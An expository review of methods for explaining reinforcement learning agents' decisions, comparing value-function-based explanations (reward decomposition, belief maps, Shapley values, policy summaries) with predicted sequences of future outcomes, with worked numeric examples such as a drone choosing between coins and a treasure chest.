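# Explaining reinforcement learning policies by the sequence of future outcomes, compared with explanation by value functions

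## What does the value of an action leave out?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Its actions change its surroundings, and it sometimes receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Such agents play board games and video games above human level, and engineers are trying them on robots, telecommunications networks and industrial plants. Their decisions are hard to explain. Many agents compare actions by a single number, an estimate of the total reward to come. That number shows which action ranks highest, but not what the agent is on course to do. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply the missing information. Some of its methods use value functions, which produce these estimates. Others predict what will follow an action at each future step and present the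 predictions as a sequence.

### States, actions, rewards and values

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a standard control problem with two pumps and four connected tanks to test a set of language models that answer questions about a trained agent. The *state* is the information the agent has at each time step, which here is the four water levels and how far the two lower ones are from their targets. The *action* is what the agent chooses, here a voltage for each pump. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and here it reflects how well the lower tanks hold the levels set by an operator. A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A policy may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may draw an action at random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

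Rewards arrive over many steps, so the agent needs a way of adding them up. The usual one is the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h r_h$$

Here r_h is the reward h steps after the decision, so r_0 is the immediate reward. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps endless tasks manageable, because one point per step forever adds up to a finite total of 1/(1 − γ), or 20 points at γ = 0.95.

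Nobody can know the return in advance if the surroundings or the policy involve chance. Value functions average over that chance. The *state value* is the expected return from a state under the policy, and the *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return after a particular first action:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h r_h \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right] \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h r_h \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a, \pi\right]$$

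V is the average return over many runs in which the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. Q is the same average, except that the first action in each run is always a, whether or not the policy would select it, and the agent follows the policy from the next step. Q can therefore rate actions that the agent would never take, which matters to anyone who wants to ask about an alternative.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes value functions as a way to convert delayed consequences into predictions that an agent can learn. The Bellman equation makes this possible by defining the value of the current state recursively, as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent can use this equation to correct its estimates after every step, with the estimate for the next state standing in for all later rewards. However, this makes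 values less useful as explanations, because only a total passes back from each state to the one before it.

Agents use these totals in different ways. The deep Q-network (DQN), a design for playing Atari video games, takes the action with the highest action value. Other designs train a separate policy and use a value function only to guide that training.

### A drone with two paths

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone on a small grid. If the drone goes down, it collects four coins of 1 point each, at steps 1 to 4. If it goes up, it finds a treasure chest worth 4 points at step 4. The first move earns nothing on either path, and chance plays no part. With γ = 0.95, the two action values are:

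$$Q(\text{down}) = 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3 + 0.95^4 \approx 3.52$$

$$Q(\text{up}) = 4 \times 0.95^4 \approx 3.26$$

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a reward | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | |
| Down: reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Down: discounted reward | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up: reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Up: discounted reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

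A drone that takes the action with the higher value goes down, since down has a value of 3.52 and up has a value of 3.26. Both paths hold four points, but the drone collects them as four separate coins on the lower path and as a single chest at the end of the upper one. The vectors of discounted rewards are [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for down and [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for up. Someone who saw only the two values might wrongly conclude that the paths are much alike, or that the lower one holds slightly more points. The gap of about a quarter of a point comes entirely from discounting. It would vanish at γ = 1, while at γ = 0.5 the coins would be worth 0.94 and the chest only 0.25.

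Towers and colleagues turn the vectors into a sentence that a user could read: the rewards on the two paths add up to the same amount, but those on the lower path come sooner, and the discount factor gives earlier rewards more weight. The two values alone don't provide enough information to write that sentence.

### From a sequence to a value, but not back

In the drone example the entries of each vector add up to the action value. The same holds for any policy, including in surroundings full of chance, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations:

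$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h r_h\right] = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, \mathbb{E}[r_h]$$

Every expectation here assumes that the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows the policy. Towers and colleagues prove the step by taking rewards out of the expectation one at a time, first the immediate reward, then the reward at step 1, and so on. The equation holds even if the rewards depend on one another. For example, a gust that blows a drone off course at the first coin may also make it miss the other three.

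Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, state the identity for more than rewards. They let the user choose an *outcome function*, which fixes what to track at each step. It can be the reward, one part of the reward, or whether some event occurs, such as a tank running over. Write O_h for the expected outcome h steps after the action. The list O_0, O_1, O_2 and so on is the *outcome sequence*. If the outcome is an event that counts 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, each entry is simply the probability of the event at that step. Putting the outcome in place of the reward in the formula for Q gives a *general value function*, and the identity becomes:

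$$Q_o^{\pi}(s,a) = O_0 + \gamma\, O_1 + \gamma^2 O_2 + \gamma^3 O_3 + \dots$$

Towers and colleagues include the discount in each entry, whereas Ruggeri and colleagues apply it only when they add up the entries. Under the second convention, the drone's sequences are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, which most people will find easier to read.

An explanation can't list infinitely many outcomes, so it stops at some *prediction horizon* H. Ruggeri and colleagues bound how much value this omits. If every outcome lies between −1 and 1, the steps from H onwards add or subtract at most γ^H/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, where the largest possible value is 20, this limit is 15.5 for a horizon of 5 steps, about 1.5 for 50 steps and 0.12 for 100. These are worst cases, and in the drone example five steps cover everything. But for an agent that runs without end, a short list could leave out most of the value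 it is supposed to explain.

A value also differs from an agent's estimate of it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour (such as the expected return) and predictions of those outcomes as three separate things to explain. The identity above concerns the true expectations, but a trained agent has only estimates. An outcome sequence learned separately is another estimate and may not add up to the agent's estimated value, in which case at least one of the two is wrong.

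The sequence of expected rewards cannot be recovered from one action value alone, as Towers and colleagues note. Adding 1 point at any step and removing 1/γ points at the next changes the sequence but leaves the value the same. A chest of about 4.33 points at step 4 would have the same value as the drone's four coins, as would 3.71 points at step 1 or 3.52 points straight away. One action value gives only one equation, while the sequence has an unknown for every step. It is harder to say whether the values of all states together would determine the sequence.

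### Timing, purpose and spread

The drone example shows that an action's value leaves out timing. Ruggeri and colleagues attribute this to how a value function sums rewards over many possible courses of events and an unlimited future, which removes any record of when and where each reward arrives. The loss matters most when rewards are delayed. Kim and colleagues add the inverse response, familiar to control engineers, in which an action's immediate effect is the opposite of its later one. An operator who sees a tank level move away from its target after the agent's latest adjustment has reason to intervene, unless something shows that the level should recover and roughly when. The action's value could be high without showing either.

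An action value also combines rewards from different sources. Designers often build a reward out of several parts, and an agent may rate an action highly because it serves one part well at the expense of another. In the tank system, each pump sends water to more than one tank, so the goals for the two lower tanks can conflict. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposes splitting the reward into types that mean something to a person, so that a user can compare the trade-offs between two actions. For the drone, going down is worth 3.52 from coins and nothing from chests, while going up is worth nothing from coins and 3.26 from chests. The split shows which kind of reward each action is expected to bring, but not when. One coin worth 3.71 points at step 1 would produce the same split as four coins in a row.

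The two repairs do not exclude each other. Kim and colleagues write the action value as a double sum, over K parts of the reward and over time:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h r_{h,k}\right]$$

where r_{h,k} is the k-th part of the reward at step h. Adding over time first gives one total for each part. Adding over the parts first gives one total for each step. Leaving both sums undone gives a table with a row for each part and a column for each step, which holds more information than either list and takes longer to read.

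An action value also leaves out how much the return varies from run to run, because it is an average. Suppose that the drone's chest holds 8 points but is there on only half of the runs. The expected reward at step 4 is still 4 and the action value is still 3.26, although the drone now gets nothing half of the time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this with two policies that have the same expected return from the same state and action but different distributions of returns. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents should learn the whole distribution of the return, whereas the common approach models only its mean. They aimed to improve learning rather than explanation, and their algorithm achieved the best results of its time on a suite of Atari games.

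The changed chest also shows that predicting the expected reward at each step does not recover the spread of possible rewards. The sequence of expected rewards is 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 for both the chest that always gives 4 points and the chest that may give 8. Splitting an average by time step or by source of reward produces smaller averages, which still leave out the spread.

### Who asks about a single action

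An explanation of a single action tells a user why the agent took it, a question that Kim and colleagues call central to the field, whereas a description of the whole policy tells a user how the agent tends to behave across all states. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 176 that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain stretches of behaviour. The work on single actions takes two main approaches. In 54 papers, the explanation identifies the features of the current state that led to the choice, for instance by highlighting parts of a game screen. In 31, it describes what the agent can expect to follow from the action. Explanations by value functions and by outcome sequences both belong to this second group.

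Explaining a decision by its future outcomes makes more sense for a reinforcement learning agent than for an image classifier. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out that each classification is independent of the others, while an agent's next state depends on what it did in the previous one. The reward for an action may also come many actions later, so the current state alone may not explain the action.

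Developers ask for explanations to find faults, or because they are baffled. Dazeley and colleagues describe the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators and changed the course of the game. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, reportedly could not explain the move until he had examined the program's calculations. More routinely, developers need explanations during training. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues observe that learning can fail for many reasons and that standard methods offer few tools for finding the cause. They split value estimates by reward component to help designers look for it.

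When the agent does something odd while the plant is running, the operator has to decide whether to override it. Operators usually know the process far better than they know machine learning, so an explanation in terms of water levels over the next few minutes will help them more than one in units of discounted reward.

The people an agent affects may have no access to it. Dazeley and colleagues note that people who share a space with an agent will not automatically know its aim. If they don't, a number that measures progress towards that aim is of little use to them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) discusses a system that warns a clinician about high-risk patients. An explanation designed around the clinician's needs can easily overlook the patient, who has the most at stake. The example concerns a prediction rather than a learned policy, but the same problem applies to policies. Clinicians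 also differ in how much time they can give to an explanation, as a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor do. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds regulators and auditors to those who need explanations. They look for formality and accountability, which may conflict with the simplicity that end-users want.

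## What can explanations built on value functions show?

The simplest use of action values is to compare them. A developer can print the values of all the actions in a state and see which is highest and by how much. For the drone, the list would be 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The list has only one number per action, however long the task lasts. The values also cover the whole future, whereas an outcome sequence stops at its prediction horizon. Agents such as the DQN also use these values to choose their actions, though agents that train a separate policy do not.

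### Finding the states that matter

Action values can also help people decide which moments of an agent's behaviour to look at. A trained agent passes through far more states than anyone could review. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm that picks a few of them for a summary, and found that people judged agents' capabilities better with these summaries than with baseline ones. The algorithm looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst action value:

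$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes how the algorithm runs the agent in simulation and fills a summary of fixed size. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, the algorithm swaps the two. It also keeps some neighbouring states and actions for context. The summary can end up with several clips of nearly the same scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This can keep less important but different scenes in the summary.

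Which gap to use depends on the task. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used the gap between the best and worst actions for an agent that drives on a highway, but the gap between the best and second-best actions for Pacman. The Pacman program accepts nine actions, but the four diagonal ones duplicate other moves. Agents often ignore these four, whose values stay low everywhere, so a gap measured from the worst action carries little information. But if two actions would save Pacman and all the others would kill it, the gap between the best two is close to zero even though the choice matters.

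Value gaps also favour scenes representative of the agent's best performance, according to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which looks for other criteria that would show the agent's limitations as well. The gaps come from the agent's own estimates, so an agent that has never learned that a cliff is dangerous may show no gap at the cliff's edge. A gap also does not show what is at stake in a decision. The drone's two prizes differ, but the gap at its first decision is only 0.26, which would make that decision a poor candidate for a summary.

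### Splitting a value by source of reward

To see what makes up a gap, one has to split the values. Among the works that explain an action by its expected outcomes, Saulières counted 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe rewards, often through reward decomposition. In this method, each type of reward c gets an action value of its own, which counts only rewards of that type:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

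To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the values type by type:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c^{\pi}(s,a_1) - Q_c^{\pi}(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂. Suppose that a more elaborate drone earns rewards of four types, and that the differences between going down and going up are these:

| Reward type | Coins | Chests | Battery | Collisions | Sum |
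|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down minus up | +5 | +2 | +1 | −4 | +4 |

Going down is worth 4 points more overall, even though it is expected to lose more points to collisions. A user can take in a whole row with four types of reward, but OpenAI's Dota 2 agent had more than ten, and a shorter list would help there. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum exceeds that of the negative reasons. Here the negative reasons total 4, so the +5 for coins is enough by itself. A program finds the set by adding positive reasons, largest first, until their sum exceeds the negative total.

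If coins counted for only +3, they would no longer suffice, and the set would also have to include the +2 for chests. To show why both are necessary, the explanation includes a second set, the smallest group of negative reasons that would outweigh the first set if it lost its weakest member. Here the second set consists of collisions, because without chests, the −4 for collisions would outweigh the +3 for coins.

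The components are only as good as the method that learns them, and an obvious method goes wrong. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which other researchers had designed to speed up learning, trains each component as if it alone would choose the next action. Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues use, first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value and then updates every component on the assumption that the agent will take it:

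$$\text{HRA target: } r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a') \qquad \text{drQ target: } r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})$$

The difference was clear in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly walked into a wall until the episode ran out, instead of moving up to take the treasure. Its decomposed values showed that the gold component predicted extra gold for every action except taking the treasure, which ends the episode, as though the agent would collect the gold bars afterwards. The treasure component still predicted that the agent would get the treasure. Each component's values were based on the policy that was best for that component alone, so no single policy could achieve their sum.

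Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the components of drQ converge to the correct values for the optimal policy when the agent stores its values in a table, under the usual conditions for Q-learning. There is no such proof for neural networks, but in Cliffworld, where they could calculate the true components, the errors fell nearly to zero. Septon and colleagues trained their highway and Pacman agents with HRA instead of drQ. An HRA agent chooses its actions using the sum of the components, so the bars shown to users are faithful in that sense. But a single bar need not match the reward of that type that the agent will go on to collect.

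Decomposing values has exposed faults that a total would conceal. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing in which designers make learning easier by adding small *shaping rewards* for things like low speed and closeness to the pad. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the preference for firing the main engine over doing nothing came almost entirely from the shaping rewards for speed and distance. They also found large positive values for reward types that could only bring penalties. The optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights, had produced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified, and a normal-looking positive total would have hidden the problem. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports a similar fault in a strategy game, where some components predicted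 unwarranted penalties for attacking friendly units.

Components can also show priorities that the designer's list of rewards would not suggest. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pacman, an ordinary pill earns 1 point, a power pill 5, and a ghost at least 20. Yet the agent trained without special weights concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze contains so many of them. MacGlashan and colleagues extend the method to a broad class of agents with separate policies in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

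### Splitting a value by chosen features

Reward decomposition explains little when the reward has only one part, as in a game that gives reward only for a win. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) addressed this case with Tug of War, a two-player game they built inside StarCraft II. Each player has a base at one end of each of two lanes and spends money on buildings that produce soldiers. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If no base has been destroyed after 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

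Their agent predicts features that a person has chosen. One version has 17 of them: the damage to each of the four bases by each of three types of soldier, which base is weakest at the end, and whether the game lasts the full 40 waves. For each feature, the agent learns a general value function. A *combining function* C, itself learned, then turns the predicted totals into the action value:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = C\big(\hat{Q}_1(s,a),\, \hat{Q}_2(s,a),\, \dots,\, \hat{Q}_n(s,a)\big)$$

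A designer could instead train the same predictions alongside an ordinary agent. They would describe the future, but the agent might not use them, in which case a difference between the predictions for two actions would not be evidence of why the agent preferred one. In the embedded design, the action values depend only on these predictions. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and C adds them up.

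The predictions concern the agent's own policy, which in turn depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues handle this circularity by alternating between two updates. One adjusts C to improve the action value while holding the predictions fixed, and the other adjusts the predictions to fit the current policy. For agents that use tables, they prove convergence under fairly strong conditions. For neural networks, they rely on experiments. On Lunar Lander and on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the new agents eventually performed as well as standard DQNs. In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent reached a win rate of nearly 100%. When Lin and colleagues compared the predictions with simulated runs of the policy, the errors were small by the end of training.

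If C is a weighted sum, each feature contributes the difference between its two predictions multiplied by its weight. A more complicated C has no fixed weights, so Lin and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, which moves in a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the preferred one and averages how sensitive C is to each feature along the way. This average serves as the feature's weight. For example, if C multiplies two features, which are 3 and 4 for the preferred action and 1 and 2 for the other, the values are 12 and 2, a gap of 10. The first feature's weight is the average of the second feature, which is 3, and the second feature's weight is the average of the first, which is 2. Both features differ by 2, so they contribute 6 and 4. Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if the contributions add up exactly to the gap, as they do here. They then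 shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, as with reward types.

The explanations revealed some of the agents' mistakes. When the cart in CartPole was near the right end of its track, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image state, it pushed left again, towards the nearer edge, but mainly because of the pole's angle. The agent had evidently not learned how much the left edge mattered. In a Tug of War game that it lost, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had enough money to stop it, but bought only one building there, mainly because of damage it expected to inflict later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues traced this mistake to the agent's training opponent, which had never beaten it with such an attack.

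These explanations depend on someone supplying good features before training starts. Lin and colleagues argue that many applications already have them and that the explanations justify the effort. Even with good features, the total does not show when outcomes occur. In one state, the agent predicted that its top base would lose 80% of its health if it took a rejected action, but the number does not show in which of the remaining waves the damage would come. When features track changes, opposite changes also cancel in the total, so an inverse response in a water level would barely register.

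### Splitting a value by future state

Yau, Russell and Hadfield, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), split the value by where the agent expects to go. Besides its table of action values, their agent keeps a *belief map* H(s,a) for each state and action. The map lists every state-action pair in the environment and gives the number of times the agent expects to visit it after taking action a in state s, discounted and summed over time. After each step from s to a new state s′, the agent updates the map alongside the action value:

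$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the old estimate, and a* is the action with the highest value in s′. The symbol **1** stands for a table with a 1 at the pair just visited and 0 everywhere else. The two rules are the same, except that one counts a visit where the other counts a reward. As a result, multiplying each expected visit by the reward for that pair and adding up gives the action value:

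$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\; R(x,b)$$

where R(x,b) is the reward for taking action b in state x. For the drone, the finished map for going down has entries of 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 at the four pairs where it collects a coin. Each coin is worth 1 point, so the sum is 3.52, as it should be.

In a table, this identity holds throughout training and not just at the end, provided that both H and Q start at zero. Yau and colleagues prove it by induction. Before any learning, every map is empty and every value is zero, so the two sides agree. Now suppose that they agree before some update, and write H·R for the sum of visits times rewards. After the update, the left-hand side becomes

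$$(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)\cdot R + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R + \gamma H(s',a^*)\cdot R\big) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma Q(s',a^*)\big)$$

which is exactly the new action value. The visit just counted contributes the reward r, and the old maps contribute the old values. A half-trained agent's map therefore accounts for its half-trained values, mistakes included, which is what someone debugging it needs.

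The proof requires that the reward depend only on the state and action. Blackjack doesn't meet this condition because the payoff also depends on the dealer's hidden cards, so Yau and colleagues added four extra states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. Deep networks are a bigger obstacle. They start from random weights, so an untrained map and an untrained value will disagree, and the induction has no valid base case. Starting both at zero would not be enough, because each network adjusts its weights by its own approximate steps and the two can disagree after an update. Both can still converge to good estimates, but their agreement has to be checked.

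The maps can be quite informative. In blackjack, when the player has a hand worth 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for taking a card peaks at 20 because so many cards count as ten. In a game where a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger, the two best actions at one point had values of 7.71 and 7.08, and their maps showed two different routes to the same goal. Yau and colleagues also prove that such a map cannot, in general, be derived from the values after training, so the agent must learn it during training. The agent may then act differently from how the map suggests it will.

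The size of belief maps limits their use in practice. For CartPole, Yau and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 states, which with two actions makes 324 state-action pairs. The agent needs 324 action values, but a complete set of belief maps has 324 × 324 entries, or about 105,000. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a small set of human concepts instead of all states, so that a chess program might explain a move by a pinned piece it expects later in the game.

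Belief maps also obscure when a visit will happen. An entry of 0.81 at γ = 0.95 could mean a certain visit four steps from now or an 86% chance of a visit at the next step. At γ = 1, which Yau and colleagues used in their experiments, the entries don't depend on delay. Early in a taxi run, the outward and return journeys overlap in the map, and the possible routes reduce to one only as the taxi nears its goal.

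Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions* (2023), avoid the enormous table by letting users group the possible next states. They train an extra network, called a state-wise critic, for each group. If the groups don't overlap and together cover every possibility, the action value is the average of the critics' values, weighted by probability:

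$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k p_k\, Q_k(s,a)$$

where p_k is the probability that the next step falls in group k, and Q_k is the action value if it does. Each critic learns only from steps in its own group. If it also used its own estimate for everything after that step, it would end up describing a world in which the same kind of event happened every time. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore take the later value from the agent's own network.

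The method was tested on a simulated power company that places generator vehicles in three areas before an accident cuts the supply. Each of four critics covered one type of accident. The agent put 15 vehicles in each area, and the average of the critics' estimates for that choice was within 3.5% of the agent's own. A user might have preferred to place 20, 15 and 10. The critics' estimates showed that this plan would cope better with a severe accident in the first area but leave the third exposed, and that the agent's plan was better on average. Training took about five times as long with the four critics. However, the method separates possible outcomes only at the next step, and each critic combines everything later into a single number.

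### Tracing a value to what the agent observes

Another approach divides a value among the features of the current state, such as the four water levels in the tank system. It usually relies on the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players. The rule imagines the players joining one at a time, records how much the result changes when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. With n players, player i receives

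$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where F is the set of all players, C is a group without player i, and v(C) is what that group achieves. In this case the players are features, and v(C) is a value calculated with only the features in C known.

The explanation depends heavily on what it means for a feature to be unknown. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates this with a car that follows road signs, each of which gives a direction and a distance. The car loses 1 point per move and earns 10 on arrival, so the value is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Someone who could not read the sign would predict the average, 8.5. At the first junction, knowing the sign lowers the prediction by 0.5, and direction and distance each contribute −0.25.

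The other calculation hides the sign from the car itself, so it measures how much each feature helps the car earn the return, whereas the first measures how much it helps an observer predict the return. At the first junction, both turnings lead to the goal by equally long routes, so hiding the sign doesn't lower the expected return and both features get zero. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, so a car that had to guess would expect 4 points instead of 9. Each feature gets half the difference, 2.5, if either one alone is enough to choose the right turning.

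Noughts and crosses is a starker example. Between two perfect players, every game ends in a draw and every state has a value of zero. Even when the agent must block a line or lose, no square helps to predict the result, so the first calculation gives all nine squares zero credit. The second calculation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

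Exact calculation soon takes too much computation, because the number of feature groups doubles with each added feature. A 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper has 16 features, 65,536 groups and roughly 175,000 states. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* puts this near the limit of what is feasible. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate the results for all states at once and to keep those estimates current as the agent's policy changes. *ReShap* (2026) applies Shapley values to the policy's output, so it explains the chosen action without dividing a value among the features.

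A Shapley explanation attributes a value to features of the current state. It can show that a high water level lowered the expected return, but not whether the expected loss would come from an overflow in the next minute or gradually over the next hour. The explanation could in principle be broken down by time step. Because Shapley values are linear, one could attribute the predicted outcome at each step to the features, and the discounted attributions would add up to the attribution for the whole value. This would require a prediction for each step, which an ordinary value function does not supply.

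## Can the expected future be recovered from an agent that is already trained?

An engineer has to set up belief maps and embedded features before training starts. Many people who want an explanation have only a trained agent, and can only look up its values and watch what it does. Yau and colleagues argue that the expected future behind those values can no longer be recovered at that point, and they give a short proof. The proof holds for someone who has only the values, but the agent's actions carry information that its values lack.

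### Two futures with the same value

The proof uses a game of two moves without discounting. The first move, up or down, earns nothing. The second ends the game:

| First move | Leads to | Then up | Then down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | state 1 | 2 points, ends in state 3 | 1 point, ends in state 4 |
| Down | state 2 | 1 point, ends in state 5 | 2 points, ends in state 6 |

Both first moves have an action value of 2, because a good player can earn 2 points after either. One optimal policy ends in state 3 and another ends in state 6. The starting state has a value of 2 under both, so nobody can tell from that value where the agent is heading. Yau and colleagues call this *value ambiguity*. They prove that if a task has more than one optimal policy, no method is guaranteed to reconstruct the expected future from the values after training. This rules out, for example, predicting what an agent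 will do from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

An agent has many values, and someone with the whole table can see that up is the better move in state 1. If they also have a map of the game, they can work out that moving up first leads to state 1 and then to state 3. The only thing they can't determine is which first move the agent will choose, because the options are tied and the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties.

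However, this reasoning relies on the map, because even a complete table of action values does not determine the sequence of outcomes unless one also knows where each action leads. Suppose the first move up led to state 2 and the first move down led to state 1. Every action value would stay the same, but going up would now end in state 6. The timing of rewards could also differ. If going up ended the game at once with 2 points, its value would still be 2 and no other entry in the table would change, but the reward sequence would be 2 instead of 0, 2.

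The theorem therefore applies to values alone. It doesn't rule out running the finished policy, with its rule for breaking ties, and recording what happens, or gathering new data and training a separate predictor on it.

Neither of these recovers the future that the agent based its values on during training. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its belief map overstated the risk of going bust, which explained why it stopped taking cards too early. Simulated hands would not reveal this mistaken belief, because the simulator deals from the true odds. But running the policy is the better choice for an operator who wants to know what a plant will do in the next ten minutes.

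### Running the policy

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) shows how to build explanations from such runs. The method needs a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. This can be the simulator in which the agent trained or a separate model learned from data. A rollout starts from the current state and the action in question. The model supplies the next state, the policy picks an action there, and this repeats for as many steps as the explanation should cover. The model can also simulate an alternative plan that the user has in mind.

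A list of raw states would mean little to most users. In van der Waa and colleagues' example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a forest, some traps and a monster that moves towards it. Each state consists of coordinates and the contents of neighbouring tiles, which classifiers convert into statements such as "next to the forest". Another function predicts the outcomes of each action, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap, and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad. A template then turns the run into a few sentences about what the agent will mostly do, which situations it will meet and what the outcomes will be. Someone has to choose the concepts and train the classifiers, but the agent does not need to change.

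If chance plays a part, each run may turn out differently. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest showing the most probable path, which they construct by taking the likeliest transition at every step. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this may leave out much of what could happen. Suppose that each of an agent's moves fails with probability 0.1. The likeliest path over ten moves has no failures, but its probability is only

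$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Exactly one failure, at 0.39, is more probable than none. The path without failures is still the most probable single path, because one failure could occur in any of ten places and each of those ten paths has a probability of only about 0.04. If a failed move meant falling into a trap, the explanation would describe a safe journey even though 65% of journeys would end in a trap.

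Taking the most likely transition at every step may not find the most likely path. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. Going left leads to one of three places with equal probability, and going right always leads to the same place. The step-by-step method goes left and ends up with a path of probability 0.2, while the path on the right has probability 0.4.

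Averaging over many rollouts avoids both problems. If o_h is the outcome at step h of a run, the estimate from N runs is

$$\hat{O}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_h^{(i)}$$

With a correct simulator, this gets as close to the true expected outcome as one likes, given enough runs. The error for an event with probability p is typically about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

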